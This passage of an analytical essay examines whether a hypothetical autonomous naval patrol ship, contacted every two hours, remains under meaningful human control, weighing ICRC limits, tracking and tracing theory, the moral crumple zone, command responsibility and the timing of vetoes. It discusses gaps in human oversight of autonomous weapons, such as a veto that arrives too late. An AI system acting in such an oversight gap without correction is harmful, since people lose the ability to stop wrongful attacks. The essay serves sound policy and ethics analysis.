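Advance care directives have helped some patients, but Devitt acknowledges a "wealth of evidence" that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and the possibilities are hard to discuss in enough depth beforehand. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for. This reply is reasonable for machines operating in empty ocean but less convincing for those in a busy strait.

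The commander's directive also differs morally from a patient's, because it concerns the lives of people who never agreed to it rather than the commander's own body. Devitt claims only that a justified autonomous weapon ought to have a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified. The proposal is therefore better understood as a way to make advance judgement careful than as proof that such judgement is enough.

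### Judging the particular attack

According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the British campaign group Article 36 put human control at the centre of the debate, arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Ekelhof quotes the group's view that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's advice, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense.

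The US government has made a similar point. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote its statement to the UN talks that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgement. But Article 36 and the US draw opposite conclusions. Article 36 wants the person to understand the individual attack better, while the US adds that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". Neither would be satisfied if the navy only gave the patrol's supervisor a button to press.

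The argument for focusing on individual attacks can be set out in steps:

1. Whether it is right to attack a ship depends on facts about that ship at that time.
2. Nobody can list all of those facts beforehand. The frigate might be carrying prisoners, rescuing survivors or trying to surrender.
3. A person who authorises attacks on a class of ship has therefore not considered everything that matters about this one.
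4. So the commander has adopted a policy on frigates and has not judged this attack.

A defender of advance judgement would probably challenge the second step. In an empty area of sea, the relevant facts may be few enough to write down, and a commander who knows of an exception can program the ship to hold fire. The critic can reply that the dangerous exceptions are the ones nobody thought of, so the commander could not have programmed the ship for them.

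Human Rights Watch prefers the word "control" because it covers "both the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to prevent harm. It criticizes the 2023 directive for removing several references to control. A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement. The patrol illustrates the difference, because the commander exercised judgement at 18:00 but nobody had the physical means to stop the attack at 23:10.

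The group wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, as well as those that target people, and to require meaningful human control over all others. It also accepts that exempting some defensive weapons from senior review may be legitimate. The patrol differs from those defensive weapons because its ship searches for a target and the navy chose how often to contact the ship.

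Some supporters of meaningful human control take a broader view of it than their opponents suggest. Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea with the political scientist Heather Roff, including in a briefing paper for a UN meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016). According to an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Moyes didn't require physical control over the weapon in his earliest arguments, and he later also counted the processes and doctrines that people build around it. But Roff and Moyes still want states to ensure that people can intervene if needed, according to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*. On the patrol, people can intervene only six times in 12 hours, so they may not be able to intervene when needed.

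Homing missiles fired from a crewed ship may fly for several minutes beyond anyone's control, and some search for their target at the end. If that is acceptable, critics of the patrol have to explain why 12 hours isn't. Their best answer is that someone who has just identified a ship can foresee most of what might happen in the next ten minutes, but much less of what might happen overnight. On that view the difference is one of degree, so evidence about how quickly the scene changes is relevant.

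### The Red Cross position

The ICRC doesn't fully agree with either side, because it proposes banning some autonomous weapons and placing several limits on the rest. As the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* notes, the ICRC is concerned with a weapon's "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets. The patrol ship could therefore steer itself without raising that concern.

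| What the ICRC asks | The patrol | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Depends on tests, and on what the enemy does to deceive the software | Uncertain |
| No targeting of people | The software looks for a ship, though it has a crew | Passes |
| Targets limited, for example to objects that are military by nature | A frigate | Passes |
| Limits on duration, area and scale | 12 hours and 400 square nautical miles, but any number of attacks | Partly passes |
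| Limits on the situation, for example no civilians present | None at 18:00, unknown afterwards | Uncertain |
| Supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Contact every two hours | Fails |

The commander could easily fix the problem of scale by permitting only one attack, but the supervision requirement is harder to meet. The ICRC asks for timely intervention in combination with the other limits. A navy that cited this combination to argue that an empty sea and a short mission make up for infrequent contact would therefore be arguing for an exception. The argument has some force, since each limit reduces how much can go wrong between contacts.

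### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered the most developed theory of meaningful human control in 2018. It sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. As Baum and colleagues explain them, tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and tracing requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. Neither condition explicitly requires continuous contact. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise accepts that tracking can hold when people influence events only indirectly, but adds that the system must reliably recognise its surroundings and its targets.

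A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. For the patrol, that suggests some questions about the attack at 23:10:

- Would the ship have held fire if the vessel had been a tanker? Yes, if its software classifies ships well.
- Would it have held fire if the frigate had shown a white flag? Only if it could recognise a surrender.
- Would it have held fire if the two governments had agreed a ceasefire at 22:30? No, because it couldn't learn of the ceasefire until midnight.

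Even without contact, the patrol can therefore track facts that the ship can sense. To track facts that only people elsewhere know, it needs either a timely message or an order that expires before those facts are likely to change. How much contact the patrol needs depends on how many such facts are relevant.

A system can also track narrow reasons and miss broad ones. Baum and colleagues take an example from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in which a self-driving car brakes and merges perfectly but doesn't follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, if the commander wants to keep frigates away from a landing beach, the ship might correctly identify a damaged frigate that is heading home and sink it, although this does nothing to protect the beach.

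Obeying the commander isn't enough either. Baum and colleagues cite the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, who argues that the system should track reasons that justify an action, not merely those that motivate the person in charge. A ship that carried out a commander's wish for revenge would not be under meaningful control in this sense.

A commander's signature on the order may not be enough to satisfy tracing. For example, an engineer might know that the software confuses the frigate with a coastguard cutter in heavy rain, while the commander doesn't. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reads the theory as requiring the conditions to hold for only some of the people involved, so the engineer's knowledge might be enough. That seems too weak for a weapon, because the person who gave the order didn't know about the danger. A practical check would be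 to show the commander 20 simulated encounters before departure and ask whether the ship would fire in each. If the commander often guesses wrong, the order is based on too little understanding of how the ship behaves.

Baum and colleagues build on the theory to defend oversight exercised before a system acts. The supervisor writes down the system's purposes, what it may do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must call for help. Afterwards the supervisor inspects the results and revises the instructions. In their example, a researcher whose correspondence assistant turns away too many students can correct it the next week. A ship's supervisor cannot undo the sinking of the wrong vessel, and so would have to revise the instructions through simulations and exercises.

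They also see advance oversight as a complement to intervention, and hold that people should postpone using a high-risk system they can't oversee in this way. Their account therefore supports the patrol only if the navy has already rehearsed it thoroughly, and gives no reason to abandon the two-hourly contacts.

### Who gets the blame?

Suppose an autonomous ship sinks a vessel at 23:10, and the vessel turns out to be a trawler. The supervisor on duty opens the report at midnight, and their name is in the watch log.

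The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator in a badly designed automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She argues, for example, that public accounts of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447 concentrated more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems they were working with. Blaming the patrol's supervisor would be more obviously unfair, because the supervisor couldn't have done anything between 22:00 and midnight.

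Elish's argument also gives a navy reason not to call the patrol "human-supervised" just because someone is on duty. That person may reassure the public beforehand and take the blame afterwards without having had any control over the attack. Devitt uses Elish's idea to describe soldiers who should not count as responsible because their role in a system has deprived them of independent judgement, awareness or the ability to act.

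The usual reply is that responsibility belongs to command. Hepworth and colleagues reject talk of an "accountability gap" because a weapon's deployment always follows a chain of human decisions. Devitt quotes the legal scholar Rain Liivoja and his co-authors, who argue that a device can remain under command even if the responsible person is far away and acted earlier, as long as an identifiable person directs it and answers for its behaviour.

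Navies already hold people responsible for events they weren't directing at the time. The captain of USS Fitzgerald was in his cabin during the 2017 collision, and the Navy still removed him from command. That can be fair because a captain trains the crew, writes the standing orders and decides when they must wake him. The patrol's commander similarly controlled the class, the square and the hours.

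In law, "command responsibility" usually means, more narrowly, that commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A ship can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply directly, and prosecutors would have to examine the commander's own decision to use the ship. If that decision was careful and what happened to the trawler was a freak error, nobody may be guilty of a crime.

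Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable from being to blame. On their account, a person who had the opportunity to take precautions must explain their choices even if they weren't at fault. The commander would have to explain why the order covered this class and this area, and why contact every two hours seemed enough. The supervisor, who chose none of these things, would only have to explain what they did during those contacts.

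Command responsibility is a good reply to Elish if investigators follow the chain of command upwards, but having a chain doesn't guarantee that they will. A navy could make it more likely by naming the accountable officer before departure and giving that officer the power to refuse the mission or shorten the contact interval.

### How fast do things change?

Wood and colleagues observe that whether a weapon's use is permissible usually depends more on the context and limits of that use than on the weapon itself. Changing the details of the patrol shows which details matter to each side.

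A civilian ship at 15 knots travels 180 nautical miles in 12 hours. If the commander judges only once, at 18:00, that judgement has to allow for every vessel that could reach the square by 06:00, an area of about 117,000 square nautical miles. Suppose instead that a supervisor is in contact every two hours and gets a new survey each time, and that the autonomous ship's permission lapses unless the supervisor renews it. Each judgement then has to allow only for vessels within 30 nautical miles of the square, an area of about 5,600 square nautical miles. With contact every 30 minutes, the area falls to about 1,200.

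This suggests that infrequent contact can help people update judgements they made in advance, a use that the debate about vetoes tends to miss. A message every two hours is reasonable for this purpose, even though it is a poor way to stop an attack.

In exercises, a navy could record how often supervisors change or withdraw the permission after seeing the latest information. If they did so for one contact in three, defenders of advance judgement should concede that the orders go out of date too quickly. A rate of one in 500 should make the patrol much easier to accept for critics who object that circumstances may change.

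### Can the ship recognise its target?

Suppose the enemy has sold two frigates of the same class to a neutral neighbour, or fitted a merchant ship with a transmitter that imitates the frigate's radar. The order hasn't changed, but it now covers ships the commander didn't have in mind.

Devitt warns against relying on a system's own confidence. Software may report 95 per cent confidence that an image shows an enemy truck when the enemy has set up cardboard decoys, or when fog makes every vehicle look like a truck. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, which may not match the real world.

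A convincing test would therefore include bad weather, vessels the developers haven't seen, and a team that tries to deceive the ship. If error rates stayed low, critics who doubt the technology should become less opposed, and if the rates rose sharply, supporters should limit the order to individual ships that people have identified. Neither result would change the mind of someone who believes a person must consider each life-and-death decision, since that objection doesn't depend on how often the software is right.

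### Are civilians likely to be there?

With the same software, the risk of attacking the wrong vessel depends on how many other vessels are in the square. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of frigates and mistakes one in 200 other vessels for a frigate. If one frigate and five other vessels pass through, about 3 per cent of the ship's attacks would hit the wrong vessel on average. If a fishing fleet brings the number of other vessels to 50, the share rises to about 21 per cent.

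The ICRC's example of a suitable restriction would rule out the patrol while the fleet is present, and many defenders of advance judgement would probably agree. They could argue for closing the area to shipping, but civilian vessels might still enter it. A navy could check how often this happens by comparing its 18:00 surveys with the vessels present in similar areas over the next 12 hours. If civilian vessels regularly turned up despite warnings, the defenders' assumption of an empty sea would be wrong. If almost none did over hundreds of nights, critics would have less reason to worry about civilians, though they could still object that a frigate's crew might be attacked while trying to surrender.

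### Does a late veto count?

The ship fires 20 minutes after it classifies the frigate. If the supervisor needs 5 minutes to respond, the earlier formula for contact intervals gives a one-in-eight chance that a veto could arrive in time.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a useful measure for cyber weapons, based on the time between an action becoming visible to the people who deployed the weapon and becoming irreversible. The scale runs from 0, if both happen at once, to 1, if people have hours or more. On the patrol, the people who deployed the ship learn of the attack 50 minutes after it has fired, which falls below the scale's minimum of 0.

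The same paper combines this with scores for understanding, prediction, override and audit. Override has the greatest weight, at 0.30, so a weapon that nobody could override might still score 0.70 out of 1. People who consider a veto essential would reject this method, because good records can't make up for being unable to stop an attack. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) requires human and institutional control over matters such as a mission's purpose and boundaries, but it requires intervention only "where feasible". The patrol could pass that test, though the navy would have to explain why more frequent contact wasn't feasible.

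The commander could make the veto real by ordering the ship to report every target and wait for an answer. In this case it would wait 70 minutes, from 22:50 until midnight. A frigate at 25 knots covers 29 nautical miles in that time and could easily leave the square. An alert channel that is always available would reduce the wait to minutes, until the enemy jammed it. A commander who insists on a veto therefore has to accept that some frigates will escape, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether the veto is worth that loss.

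Defenders and critics of advance judgement should at least be able to agree not to count the one-in-eight veto as control over this attack. The defenders' case rests on what happened before 22:50, so they don't need the veto, and it isn't enough to satisfy the critics.

Researchers could test how useful a timely veto would be by giving trained officers the ship's sensor picture and 15 minutes to decide, and including some cases in which the software has made a mistake. If the officers caught most of the mistakes, a patrol without a timely veto would be giving up a valuable safeguard. If they approved nearly everything, as the evidence on automation bias suggests they might, critics would have to defend the veto on moral grounds or demand better conditions for the officers. A navy could also revise the order before the next patrol to address the mistakes the officers caught.
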